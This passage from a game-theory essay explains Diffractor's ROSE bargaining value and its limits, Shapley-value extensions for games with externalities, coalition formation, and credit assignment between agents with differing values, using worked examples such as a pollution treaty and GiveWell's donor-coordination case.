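To cover two active players, Diffractor imagines that one of them moves first and the other simply does what is best for themselves in response. The player who moves first can pay the other to choose the response with the highest total instead. The payment only has to make up what the other player would have got by suiting themselves. If x is player 1's plan, y is player 2's response and the g's are their payoffs, the amount left for player 1 is

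E₁(x) = max over y of [ g₁(x, y) + g₂(x, y) ] − max over y of g₂(x, y).

This is player 1's extractable surplus. Let E₁ be the largest amount that player 1 can reach by choosing x, define E₂ in the same way for player 2, and let s be the best total in the whole game. The ROSE values are

s/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2 for player 1 and s/2 − (E₁ − E₂)/2 for player 2.

The formula has the same form as the coco value, but it compares how much each player can extract instead of how far each can get ahead of the other. A button that destroys 1,000 of player 2's payoff is useless to player 1, because it lowers both terms in E₁(x) by 1,000, so their difference stays the same.

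Tossing a coin to decide who moves first gives the same values. If player 1 moves first, player 1 would get E₁, but player 2 then suggests switching to the best plan overall, promises player 1 E₁ for agreeing, and keeps s − E₁. If player 2 moves first, the roles are reversed. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what that player gets in the two cases.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers can make $240 a day between them. The coco value gives $95 to the seller who earns $1 per hot dog and $145 to the one who earns $2.

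- Suppose the $1 seller moves first and goes to the beach. The $2 seller could earn 100 by competing there. If he goes to the airport instead, he earns 80 and the $1 seller earns 100. The $1 seller therefore pays him 20 and is left with 80. In the best plan overall, the $1 seller still gets 80 and the $2 seller gets the other 160.
- Suppose the $2 seller moves first and goes to the beach. The $1 seller could earn 50 by competing there, or 40 at the airport, so the $2 seller pays him 10 to stay at the airport. The $1 seller gets 50 and the $2 seller gets 190.

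The averages are 65 for the $1 seller and 175 for the $2 seller. Neither seller makes an empty threat in the coco calculation, since each would really go to the beach if the talks failed. The ROSE value still moves 30 from the $1 seller to the $2 seller, so it does more than remove threats. Whoever moves first takes the whole gain from the deal they arrange, which here favours the seller with more to gain.

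Diffractor also describes the ROSE value as an equal split of the gains from a gentler disagreement point. Each player claims the order of moves that suits them, works out what the other would get in that order, and refuses to let the other have more. The $1 seller would allow the $2 seller 160, and the $2 seller would allow the $1 seller 50. Moving from that total of 210 to 240 gains 30, and splitting the gain equally gives the $1 seller 65 and the $2 seller 175.

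Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, proposed that idea for dealing with people whose idea of fairness differs from yours. If somebody offers you 40 out of 100 and you think 50 is fair, you accept with probability just under five-sixths. The other person's 60 is then worth slightly less than 50 on average, so they gain nothing by being greedy, but most deals still go through.

### The bomb in the group house

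With three or more players, one could define a coalition's worth as its ROSE value against everyone else, then average marginal contributions as the Shapley value does. Diffractor found that this can give a player less than they could guarantee alone.

The counterexample is a shared house containing a bomb that will explode unless somebody puts a dollar into it. The bomb is a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Four housemates each get 10 if the house survives and 0 if it doesn't. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but the averaging gives it −0.6.

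The reason is that a side with the bomb and at least one housemate does better by spending 1 to prevent the explosion. When there are housemates on both sides, the bomb therefore lowers the worth of the side it joins by 1. It has no effect if it arrives before or after all the housemates, but in a random order of five players it arrives between housemates three times in five, so its value is −0.6. With nine housemates, its value would be −0.8. Nobody then pays the bomb enough, so it explodes, and the housemates lose 40 between them when a dollar would have prevented it.

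Diffractor found a fix shortly before publishing the post. It puts all the players in a random order instead of using contests between two coalitions. With three players, it works as follows.

1. Player 3 would do whatever is best for player 3, given what the others have done. Anyone who wants player 3 to do something else has to match that payoff.
2. Player 2 foresees this and would choose the plan that leaves player 2 the most after paying player 3.
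3. Player 1 chooses the plan that leaves player 1 the most after paying player 2, whose price already takes account of what player 3 would cost.
4. The players then join forces in order, and each claims what their joining adds to the amount that the earlier players could extract.

For n players, let W(a, b) be the total that players a to b can collect once everyone before b has moved. For the last player, W(a, n) is the largest total payoff of players a to n that player n can bring about. For every earlier player b,

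W(a, b) = max over b's plans of [ W(a, b + 1) − W(b + 1, b + 1) ].

The subtracted amount is what player b + 1 must receive to join. Player 1 gets W(1, 1). Each later player b gets the largest value of W(1, b) that the players before b could make possible, minus the corresponding value of W(1, b − 1). A player's ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value is the average of what the player gets over all orders.

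The bomb now gets 0, because a ROSE value is always between what a player can guarantee and the most the player could get without being paid. Each of the four housemates gets 9.75, and so contributes 25 cents.

Diffractor also gives proofs that the repaired rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity in strategic games. If the proofs are right, Kohlberg and Neyman's uniqueness theorem implies that the ROSE value violates their fifth axiom, balanced threats.

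### Threats that depend on the response

Threat resistance covers only harm that is the same whatever the victim does. Diffractor acknowledges that threats can still benefit whoever makes them when the harm depends on the victim's choice. Suppose Alice has a device that makes Bob's favourite action worthless to him but has no effect if he helps her. If she moves first and switches it on, his best option is to help for 20, so she can extract 100. If Bob moves first, she gets 79 as before. Her ROSE value is 89.5, so the device gains her 10.5 at Bob's expense.

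Alice's gain doesn't depend on how much the device hurts Bob. If it lowered Bob's payoff from his favourite action by 1,000, Alice would still get 89.5, because the most she can gain by moving first is the 21 she would otherwise have paid him. Under the ROSE value, agents still have some reason to acquire such devices, but less reason to make them more harmful.

A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* raised a deeper objection. A driver with a steering wheel can adopt the policy of never turning it. If players can choose any policy they like, they can commit to a threat, so it isn't absurd to calculate the coco value on the assumption that they do. The commenter had in mind updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows whichever policy looks best in advance, even if carrying it out later harms the agent.

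The objection has a large effect in the case of Alice and Bob. If Bob's actions include the policy "help if Alice pays me 300, and harm her otherwise", and her payment counts as one of her actions, Alice gets −200 whether she pays or not. Bob can therefore extract 120 + 200 = 320 by moving first. If Alice moves first, he still gets 41. His ROSE value is the average of the two, 180.5, which is the same as he gets from guaranteed worth. It rises with the harm he can do, as his share does under the older rules.

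The ROSE value therefore resists Bob's threat only if the game excludes such policies, which Diffractor does deliberately. If Bob can choose a policy for responding to Alice, Alice can choose a policy for responding to Bob's policies, and so on without end. At every level above the lowest, each player is trying to extort something from the other. The ROSE calculation stops at the lowest level, where the player who moves first commits to an action and the other responds.

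This is a sensible convention for people designing a rule together, since they would all like to be free of extortion. It offers less protection against a Bob who can bind himself. Alice could commit to ignoring threats, but if both have committed in advance, she loses 200 and he gets nothing. Diffractor leaves open whether the ROSE value follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. A later comment reports a different rule that "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needs a lot of work.

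### The baker and the extortionist

A reader of the later post asked how an honest baker could make a living under the ROSE value. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he gains nothing by giving it to Alice or by throwing it away, so she has to pay him only a cent.

The reader's answer was that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he saves $1 by not baking, so Alice has to offer him $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want the loaf, she can promise him $2.02 if she does. On average, this covers Bob's costs but leaves him only one cent of profit, however much Alice likes bread.

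Yet Diffractor also says that if a widget is worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, the ROSE value puts the price halfway between, at $9. The two answers differ because the two games give the seller different options. The widget's owner can hold out for more because there is no sale unless the owner and the buyer agree on a price. The baker can only give the loaf away or bin it. He would do much better if the game let him say "$5 or I bin it", but that is a threat whose harm depends on the response.

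Most people would say that the baker is entitled to hold out for a price and the extortionist is not. The usual reason is that carrying out the extortionist's threat, unlike the baker's refusal to sell, would leave Alice worse off than if they had never met. A list of actions and payoffs doesn't include what would have happened if Alice and Bob had never met, so the ROSE value can't use this distinction. It gives the baker and the extortionist almost nothing if their refusals are unconditional, and rewards both if they can make their demands part of the game.

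### Several ROSE points

If players can't pay each other, the method needs an exchange rate between their payoffs, and different divisions can imply different rates. A division is a ROSE point if applying the method at the rate it implies gives that same division. Some games have several ROSE points, so Alice and Bob may still fight over which one to use.

Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which ROSE point to choose, and repeat this if necessary. In two-player bargaining, every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as a coin toss whose winner picks any outcome the other would accept rather than walk out. Each round should therefore leave them with a better fallback and less to argue about.

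Another commenter replied that one obstinate player could still threaten to wreck everything over the last small share. Diffractor agreed that someone can always do this, but thought the others could at least make sure that player didn't benefit. Diffractor also acknowledged having no proof that the repeated bargaining converges.

### Published evidence on arming

The ROSE value comes from forum posts that have not been peer-reviewed. In *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, posted on the same forum, ProgramCrafter (2024) suggested two variants, one for payments that lose part of their value in transfer, but did not develop either. However, economists have studied the incentive problem that led to the ROSE value, using other rules.

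Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two parties with a claim to the same land. Each divides its workers between making guns and producing goods. If the parties fight, more guns mean a better chance of winning all the land. They always prefer to settle, but the guns determine what each would get in a fight, and this affects the settlement. The model compares three rules for dividing the land:

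- Split the surplus: both parties gain the same amount compared with fighting.
- Equal sacrifice: both give up the same amount compared with the best deal that the other would accept.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so the guns cancel out and are wasted. The parties build the most guns when they split the surplus, fewer under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. When they split the surplus, a party that builds another gun increases its own claim and shares the loss from the smaller surplus with its rival. Under equal sacrifice, the gun also reduces the best deal its owner could hope for, which directly lowers the owner's share.

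This supports Diffractor's worry, since splitting the surplus is also the last step in Nash's procedure. But the ranking holds only if each extra piece of land is worth less than the one before. If the parties could compensate each other in money one for one, all three rules would produce the same division for any given stock of guns and give the same incentive to arm. The ranking can also fail when the parties are very different. In those cases they may prefer different rules, although Anbarci and colleagues' simulations never found splitting the surplus or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to be best for both.

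They suggest that diplomats who condemn threats while their own governments continue to arm may be doing something useful. The condemnations help maintain a norm of settling disputes without much regard to who is better armed, which gives governments less reason to buy weapons.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to a similar model. Two identical countries can trade if they settle but not if they fight. If they expect war, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on arms, so half of those resources are gone before any fighting. If they expect to settle and have little to gain from trade, they arm under every rule in the comparison, and equal sacrifice is again best for both. If they have a lot to gain from trade, either equal sacrifice or splitting the surplus can lead to peace without arms. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises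 the product of the two countries' gains over fighting, always leads them to arm.

A norm against threats must also hold when some people would gain by breaking it. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies which divisions a society can sustain most easily when its members can impose a different outcome at a cost to themselves. Depending on the assumptions about those costs, the easiest norm to sustain is Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money.

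## When a coalition's worth depends on what outsiders do

Outsiders can change what a coalition achieves without threatening anyone. A country that stays out of a climate treaty benefits when the members cut their emissions, while a country outside a trade agreement may lose sales when its neighbours sign one. Economists call these effects externalities, which are positive if a coalition gains when outsiders cooperate with each other and negative if it loses.

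A single worth, v(S), is enough if outsiders make no difference to S, or if the modeler assumes what they will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that outsiders would do whatever hurts S most. A less drastic approach is to keep a separate worth for each thing the outsiders might do. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) traces this idea to a 1963 paper by Thrall and Lucas. A partition P splits the players into coalitions so that each player belongs to exactly one. Thrall and Lucas's partition function gives S a worth, v(S, P), for every partition P that contains S.

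### Three countries and two cuts

Countries 1 and 2 can each cut pollution at a cost of 1.5, and country 3 has no pollution to cut. Each cut is worth 1 to each of the three countries. The countries can pay each other.

A country on its own won't cut, because it would pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1. Two countries acting together gain 2 from each cut, so they make every cut they can. Countries 1 and 2 pay 3 for two cuts that bring them 4, a net gain of 1, and country 3 gets a benefit of 2 without paying. Countries 1 and 3 can make only one cut, which gives them a net gain of 0.5 and gives country 2 a benefit of 1 without paying.

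| How the countries group themselves | Worth of each coalition |
| --- | --- |
| All three together | 3 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 1 for the pair, 2 for country 3 |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 alone | 0.5 for the pair, 1 for country 2 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 0.5 for the pair, 1 for country 1 |
| All separate | 0 each |

This partition function has ten entries, three more than a characteristic function would have. With ten players it would have 562,595.

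A pair faces only one outsider, so its worth is the same whatever we assume about outsiders. A single country's worth depends on whether the other two stay together. If they do, the single countries are worth 1, 1 and 2. If they split up, each country is worth 0. The table shows the calculation of country 1's Shapley value under both assumptions.

| Already there | Weight | Country 1 adds, if outsiders stay together | Country 1 adds, if outsiders split up |
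| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Country 2 | 1/6 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Country 3 | 1/6 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Countries 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Shapley value | | 11/12 | 13/12 |

Country 2 is in the same position as country 1, and country 3 gets the rest of the total of 3. The Shapley values are therefore 11/12, 11/12 and 7/6 if outsiders stay together, and 13/12, 13/12 and 5/6 if they split up. Country 3's share is 40% larger under the first assumption, although the countries can do the same things in both cases.

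Splitting up is also the worst that outsiders can do here, since nothing they do harms a country more than refusing to cut. But they would lose by it too. If country 3 leaves, countries 1 and 2 make 1 by staying together and nothing by separating. If country 1 leaves, countries 2 and 3 make 0.5 together and nothing apart. A country thinking of leaving should therefore expect the other two to stay together.

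In that case the three countries can get 1, 1 and 2 by leaving, a total of 4, but the grand coalition has only 3 to share. However they divide the 3, at least one country would do better by leaving. The Shapley values of 11/12, 11/12 and 7/6 give every country less than it would get by leaving.

### Why the axioms no longer select one division

With externalities, a player's marginal contribution to a coalition is no longer a single number, because the other members' loss when the player leaves depends on where the player goes. Suppose countries 1 and 2 have a partnership worth 1, and country 1 leaves. If country 1 stays on its own, country 2 is worth 0, so the loss is 1. If country 1 joins country 3 instead, the new pair makes a cut and country 2 gets 1 without doing anything, so the loss is 0.

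*Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) separates these effects. It defines the intrinsic marginal contribution as the loss when a player leaves and stays alone, which is 1 here. Any further change when the player joins someone else is an externality effect, here −1.

The null-player axiom now needs interpreting. One could say that a player is null only if the others lose nothing wherever the player goes, and the player earns nothing alone. Few players are null in this sense, so the axiom excludes very little. Let α be the weight we put on outsiders staying together, with the remaining 1 − α on their splitting up, and average the single countries' worths accordingly. The Shapley values become

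13/12 − α/6 for countries 1 and 2, and 5/6 + α/3 for country 3.

Every choice of α satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and this version of the null-player axiom. Young characterized the Shapley value using monotonicity instead of additivity, but that approach doesn't give a unique rule here either. De Clippel and Serrano find many rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and a natural version of Young's monotonicity condition, including some that are not additive.

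Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2013), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, show how to restore uniqueness. They assign weights to the places a departing player might go, and define the player's marginal contribution as the weighted average of the coalition's loss across those places. Shapley's four axioms then select exactly one value for each choice of weights, but they do not determine the weights.

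### Myerson's value and the average value

Roger Myerson proposed the first extension in 1977. He kept symmetry and additivity and adapted Shapley's carrier axiom, under which the members of a carrier share the whole worth of the grand coalition. In the pollution example, Myerson's value gives 3/4 each to countries 1 and 2, and 3/2 to country 3.

It is hard to decide who belongs to a carrier. Suppose three players earn 1 if they all work together, and player 1 can also earn 1 alone, but only while players 2 and 3 are working together. Every other worth is 0. Under Myerson's definition, player 1 is a carrier and takes everything, although players 2 and 3 could stop player 1's solo earnings by separating. If player 1 can instead earn 1 alone only while players 2 and 3 are apart, Myerson's value gives player 1 nothing and players 2 and 3 half each. This is hard to defend, because player 1 is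 the only player who can ever earn anything alone.

Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein proposed a different value in 2007. They require that players 2 and 3 each get the same share in both of these games, since they have a similar influence on player 1 in each. They also strengthen symmetry, so that nobody's share changes if outsiders swap the roles in which they help or hinder a coalition. Only one value satisfies these two conditions along with efficiency, the weak null-player axiom and linearity (additivity, plus the requirement that doubling every worth doubles every share).

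To calculate this value, one averages each coalition's worth over all the ways the outsiders might group themselves, then takes the ordinary Shapley value of the averages. The weights are probabilities from the Chinese restaurant process, in which outsiders arrive one at a time. The k-th to arrive starts a new group with probability 1/k and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size. Two outsiders are equally likely to be together or apart. Three outsiders form one group with probability 1/3, a pair and a single player with probability 1/2, and three separate players with probability 1/6.

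The three countries have average worths of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on their own, and the average value gives each of them 1. The Harsanyi–Shapley value also gives each of them 1, but for a different reason. Every cut helps the other side more than the side that pays for it, so no coalition smaller than all three has any threat power. The two values agree here only by coincidence. If a cut cost 1.2 instead of 1.5, country 3 would get 1.1 from the average value and 1.2 from the Harsanyi–Shapley value.

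### The externality-free value and the bounds around it

De Clippel and Serrano require that a player's share depend only on the player's intrinsic marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement also determines a single value, which they call externality-free. It is the Shapley value calculated as if outsiders split up, so the countries get 13/12, 13/12 and 5/6.

This value doesn't depend on what country 1 would get alone while countries 2 and 3 stay together. That is a little surprising, because this amount is one of country 1's own intrinsic marginal contributions. But it never appears in country 2's or 3's contributions, so their shares can't depend on it. The three shares must add up to a fixed total, so country 1's share can't depend on it either.

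De Clippel and Serrano don't recommend paying people the externality-free value. They treat it as a reference point and ask how far externalities could reasonably move the shares away from it. For this they use the version of Young's monotonicity condition that counts externality effects as well as intrinsic contributions. With three players, the limits depend on how much more each player gains than the others when the other two cooperate. Countries 1 and 2 gain 1 from this and country 3 gains 2, which gives the following ranges:

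- countries 1 and 2: between 11/12 and 13/12 each
- country 3: between 5/6 and 7/6

Any adjustment for externalities therefore has to favour country 3. It loses least by staying out, and a value that takes this into account will give it more, even though it already benefits from cuts it doesn't pay for. Myerson's division lies outside the ranges for all three countries.

The upper limit for country 3 is its Shapley value if we assume that outsiders stay together. McQuillin derived this value from axioms in 2009. *Steady Marginality* (2011) treats it and the externality-free value as the two extremes. The table compares the four values.

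| Value | Pollution example | Player 1 earns alone if 2 and 3 are together | Player 1 earns alone if 2 and 3 are apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myerson | 3/4, 3/4, 3/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Average value | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Externality-free | 13/12, 13/12, 5/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| McQuillin | 11/12, 11/12, 7/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The average value can behave strangely in large games, though it looks like a sensible compromise in small ones. In an example from de Clippel and Serrano, 101 players together earn 1 if they all cooperate. Player 1 can also earn 1 alone, but only if the other hundred all stay separate. The average value gives that arrangement a probability of 1 in 100 factorial, so player 1's advantage practically disappears and everyone gets about 1/101. The externality-free value gives player 1 about twice as much,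 2/101. A hundred strangers might well stay separate, since organising them would be difficult, but the average value's probabilities come from its symmetry conditions and not from evidence about how people behave.

Recent work has added arguments for the average value but has not removed the need to choose. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, derive it from the principle of balanced contributions, under which what one player would lose if a second left equals what the second would lose if the first left. Myerson had shown that this principle and efficiency lead to the Shapley value in ordinary games. De Clippel and Serrano get the externality-free value from the same principle by assuming that a player who leaves stays alone. Casajus and colleagues get the average value because they define the game that remains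 after a departure differently. *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities* (2026) adds a network of links between players and derives two values, one of which is the only value that satisfies balanced contributions and divides each connected group's worth among its own members.

### Whether everyone will join

All of these values divide the worth of the grand coalition, which is possible only if it forms. Ray and Vohra (1999) argue in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* that players who can choose their partners may not form it, and that determining whether they will requires predicting what outsiders will do.

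They illustrate this with three identical firms considering a cartel. Suppose that a monopolist would earn 36, two competing firms 16 each, and three competing firms 9 each. In a cartel with equal shares, each firm gets 12. A firm that leaves would get 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would then have only 16 to share, so at least one of them would get 8 or less and could do better by leaving too. Each of the three firms would then earn 9. A firm that foresees this will stay in the cartel.

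Guaranteed worth is misleading for such a firm. It is zero, as it was for the two firms in one market, implying that the firm would accept any share of the cartel's profit, however small.

In the other example, three players produce a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each gets 1 on average if all three cooperate. If one leaves, the other two keep cooperating, because they get 0.25 each that way and nothing if they separate. The one who left gets 2. The three countries are in the same position.

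Even identical players can end up with an unequal and wasteful arrangement. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) study regions that negotiate over pollution control. Each unit of control is worth 1 to every region, and a region that produces z units reduces its own payoff by z²/2. A coalition of s regions does best if each member produces s units. Each member then gets the total output of all the regions minus s²/2.

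- With two regions, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 alone, so they cooperate.
- With three, a region gets 4.5 whether it cooperates with both of the others or leaves them to form a pair. Ray and Vohra assume that it then chooses to cooperate.
- With four, full cooperation gives each region 8. A region that leaves gets 9.5, because the other three do best by staying together. They get 5.5 each, and the total falls from 32 to 26.
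- With five, a region that leaves should expect the other four to break up into one and three. It would get 10.5, and full cooperation gives it 12.5, so all five cooperate.

Full cooperation next occurs with eight regions and then with thirteen. The exact numbers depend on this simple model, but the reason for the pattern is more general. A large agreement can survive because the agreement that would replace it is too unstable for anyone to exploit.

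Eric Maskin made a similar argument in a 2003 address to the Econometric Society. In his bargaining procedure, players arrive in a fixed order and the leaders of existing coalitions bid for each newcomer. He concluded that the grand coalition forms when externalities are negative or absent, but may not form when they are positive. De Clippel and Serrano's *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (2008) shows that his first conclusion needs further assumptions when there are more than three players.

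They also analyse an example that Maskin used, in which three players can earn 24 together and the three possible pairs can earn 12, 13 and 14. A player gets 9 alone if the other two cooperate, and nothing if all three are separate. Every player benefits equally when the other two cooperate, so the externality-free value, the average value and McQuillin's value all give the same division: 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Each player would still prefer to leave and get 9. If the players announce in turn whom they will join, the first always chooses to stay alone and the other two form a pair, so the players don't earn the 24 even though all three values divide it the same way.

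Players can also be wastefully excluded when there are no externalities. Suppose an ordinary characteristic function assigns 18 to all three players together, 16, 14 and 12 to the pairs, and nothing to single players. The Shapley values are 7, 6 and 5. The members of the strongest pair would get 8 each by themselves, so they exclude the third player, and 2 units are lost. All three could do better if the third player accepted less than 5, but the fixed sharing rule doesn't allow this.

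Some doubt about what the others will do can also hold an agreement together. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026), each coalition assigns probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves. Suppose each of the three countries thinks the other two would stay together with probability p. Countries 1 and 2 then each expect to get p by leaving, and country 3 expects 2p, for a total of 4p. The 3 available is enough to keep all of them if p is at most 3/4. But if they share it by the Shapley value calculated from the same beliefs, country 3 leaves as soon as p exceeds 1/2.

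### The reply from binding agreements

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant for players who make binding agreements, and that such players would not throw away part of the total. Kohlberg and Neyman consider efficiency a reasonable axiom for evaluating a cooperative outcome, though they acknowledge that it fails in models by Maskin and by Ray and Vohra. If all three countries have authorised an arbitrator to divide the 3, the arbitrator has no reason to leave any of it undistributed.

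But Ray and Vohra's players can make binding agreements too, and they know everything relevant about one another. Unlike the arbitrator's clients, they can choose whom they bargain with, and a coalition can't admit new members once it has formed. The restriction on new members matters a great deal because if country 1 leaves and only country 2 cuts, the total is 1.5, and the countries could gain another 1.5 by bringing country 1 back. Ray and Vohra accept that the outcome should be efficient if players can always renegotiate, but they doubt that a player can profit from the option to leave without ever using it.

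Other bargaining models give the reply mixed support. In Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, players can rewrite their contracts over time, and bargaining proceeds without delay when the grand coalition is efficient. In Montero's *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (2021), a randomly chosen player makes each proposal. Players then agree without delay if every set of coalitions would profit from merging, but the coalitions they form may still be inefficient.

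Even successful renegotiation may not lead to any of the values in the table. Suppose country 1 leaves and then negotiates its return with the other two. Country 1 starts with 1, the other two start with 0.5 between them, and all three together can gain 1.5 if it returns. If the two sides split that gain equally, country 1 ends up with 1.75, and countries 2 and 3 have 1.25 between them. The total is the full 3, but each country now has a reason to be the first to leave. Country 3 doesn't need to come back, because if it leaves first, countries 1 and 2 still make both cuts and it keeps its 2.

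## Agents who value outcomes differently and cannot compensate each other

The countries in the pollution example wanted different things, but they could compensate each other with money. People who disagree about what is good often can't, because no sum would make up for a result they think is wrong. jh's objection to the Shapley value is strongest in these cases. Different methods apply depending on whether people disagree about credit for something that has already happened or about what to do next.

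### One result and several lists of worths

In an earlier example, the funder F and team A disagreed about whether F's project with team B does good or harm. To describe such disagreements in general, let each person k have their own list of worths, where vₖ(S) is how good k thinks the results of group S's work are. Each list has its own Shapley values, which satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

Additivity shows where F and A disagree. The game is the sum of two projects. Both agents value the project F runs with A at 60, so both lists give F and A 30 each for it. They disagree only about the other project, for which F's list gives F and B 15 each and A's list gives them −15 each.

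The two shares always mirror each other in this way. If we add a list v to its opposite, −v, every coalition in the combined game is worth 0, so everyone's share is 0 as well. It follows that

φ(−v) = −φ(v).

Two people who hold exactly opposite views of a result therefore agree on the size of each player's contribution, but one counts as credit what the other counts as blame.

The person whose list we use needn't share any values with the players. *Shapley Values II* includes a puzzle in which Emma and 29 creatures that care only about paperclips work together to save 30 drowning puppies and one paperclip. If all 30 participants are needed, Emma's list credits each of them with one puppy, including the 29 creatures that don't care about puppies. The creatures' lists credit each participant with a thirtieth of a paperclip.

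One way to get a single answer is to give each person's list a weight, wₖ, and add up the weighted lists. The Shapley formula is linear in the worths, so it makes no difference whether we combine the lists first or the shares afterwards:

φ(Σ wₖvₖ) = Σ wₖφ(vₖ).

If F's list has weight w and A's has weight 1 − w, B's share is 15w − 15(1 − w), or 30w − 15. B gets credit if w is above 1/2, blame if it is below 1/2, and neither if it is exactly 1/2. The dispute between F and A about B's project then becomes a dispute about w, which Shapley's axioms don't help to settle.

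Even equal weights are not fully neutral. F might measure outcomes in thousands of children vaccinated, but A's judgement that the other project does harm may have no natural unit. If A doubled every number on its list, its opinions would stay the same, but with equal weights B's share would fall from 0 to −7.5. The weights therefore have to reflect both the conversion between the two scales and how much each agent's opinion matters.

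Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, meets the same difficulty when he asks how much the world could gain from deals between people with different moral views. Even if we knew by what percentage a deal improves the world according to each view, it would still be unclear how much each view should count, and averaging the percentages properly would require comparing amounts of value across the views.

### Opposite opinions and opposite payoffs

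The rule that opposite lists give opposite shares applies to people judging results, not to people acting on opposite payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman note that reversing every payoff in a strategic game creates a game with "dramatically different strategic considerations", so its value need not follow simply from the original game's value.

We can see this with Ruth and Colin. When spite doesn't lower Ruth's own payoff, the Harsanyi–Shapley value is 3 for her and 1 for Colin. If we negate every payoff, Ruth gets −2 whatever she does, while Colin gets −2 from the formerly considerate action and 0 from the formerly spiteful one. The formerly spiteful action now gives the higher total, −2, but Ruth can threaten to take the other one, so Colin pays her 1 and each ends up with −1.

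Reversing the original shares would have given −3 and −1. Their sum, −4, is the lowest total in the new game, and two players who can make binding agreements would never accept it.

An outside critic of B's project can therefore take F's figures and reverse their signs. Team A can't always do that, because A is a player and might act on its opinion. If A tries to stop the project, F and B may respond, and the worths on everybody's list will change.

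### A donor with different priorities

In 2014, the charity evaluator GiveWell had to decide how to respond to a donor whose values differed slightly from its own. It was recommending the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports treatment for a disease caused by parasitic worms. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* explains that the donor had privately told it of a plan to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. The donor relied on GiveWell's analysis but, given these different values, put the maximum at $8.3 million.

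GiveWell could have made full use of what it knew by recommending that other people give SCI less. SCI would then have ended up with $6.3 million, and the donor's million would in effect have gone elsewhere. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, because it thought that ignoring the information would be unfair to its other readers, and that using it fully would antagonise the donor and discourage people from sharing their plans. Later that month, GiveWell made the compromise a general offer in a follow-up post, *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*. If donors wrote to say that they disagreed with a charity's maximum, GiveWell would raise it by half of what they gave.

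A reader, David Barry, suggested averaging the two preferred maximums, weighted by how much money each side was moving. This gave almost the same answer, $6.77 million, but Barry pointed out that if the donor had wanted SCI to have $25 million, the same $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million. A weighted average gives more influence to people who hold, or claim to hold, extreme opinions.

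In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere noticed that GiveWell and the donor valued outcomes on different scales that might not be comparable. He tried making a separate table of Shapley values for each scale, but this didn't lead to a solution. Instead, he had them trade certificates of impact, which are claims to the credit for a donation. In the simple version, the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell, so each gets half the credit for whatever the donor gives to SCI. The donor gives SCI half a million and uses the other half million to buy GiveWell's share of the credit. GiveWell passes that money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. SCI gets half of the donor's money, as it did under GiveWell's compromise.

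Sempere warns that this split is harsh on a donor who had a better use for the money. His appendix gives invented figures for a case in which the donor has an alternative. The figures below leave out the evaluator's own donations, which are the same whatever happens.

| Where the donor's $1 million goes | Value to the evaluator | Value to the donor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charity the donor would choose alone | 0.1 | 0.2 |
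| GiveDirectly | 1 | 1 |
| SCI | 0.5 | 2 |

The evaluator values SCI at only 0.5 because its own money has already filled what it considers SCI's most urgent needs. Both sides would rather give the money to either of the better charities than to the donor's own choice, but they disagree about which of the two should get it.

Sempere again divides the credit equally and sets the price of that credit halfway between the least the evaluator would accept and the most the donor would pay. About $660,000 then goes to SCI and $340,000 to GiveDirectly. The two prices are comparable because both sides place the same value on a dollar to GiveDirectly, which gives them a common unit. People with more serious moral disagreements may not have one.

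### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash had already found a way to do without a common unit in 1950, before he worked on variable threats. His method needs to know which pairs of payoffs the two parties could reach by agreement, including by drawing lots, and what each would get if they failed to agree. This second pair is the disagreement point, d₁ and d₂. Nash required four things of the chosen agreement:

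- No other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other.
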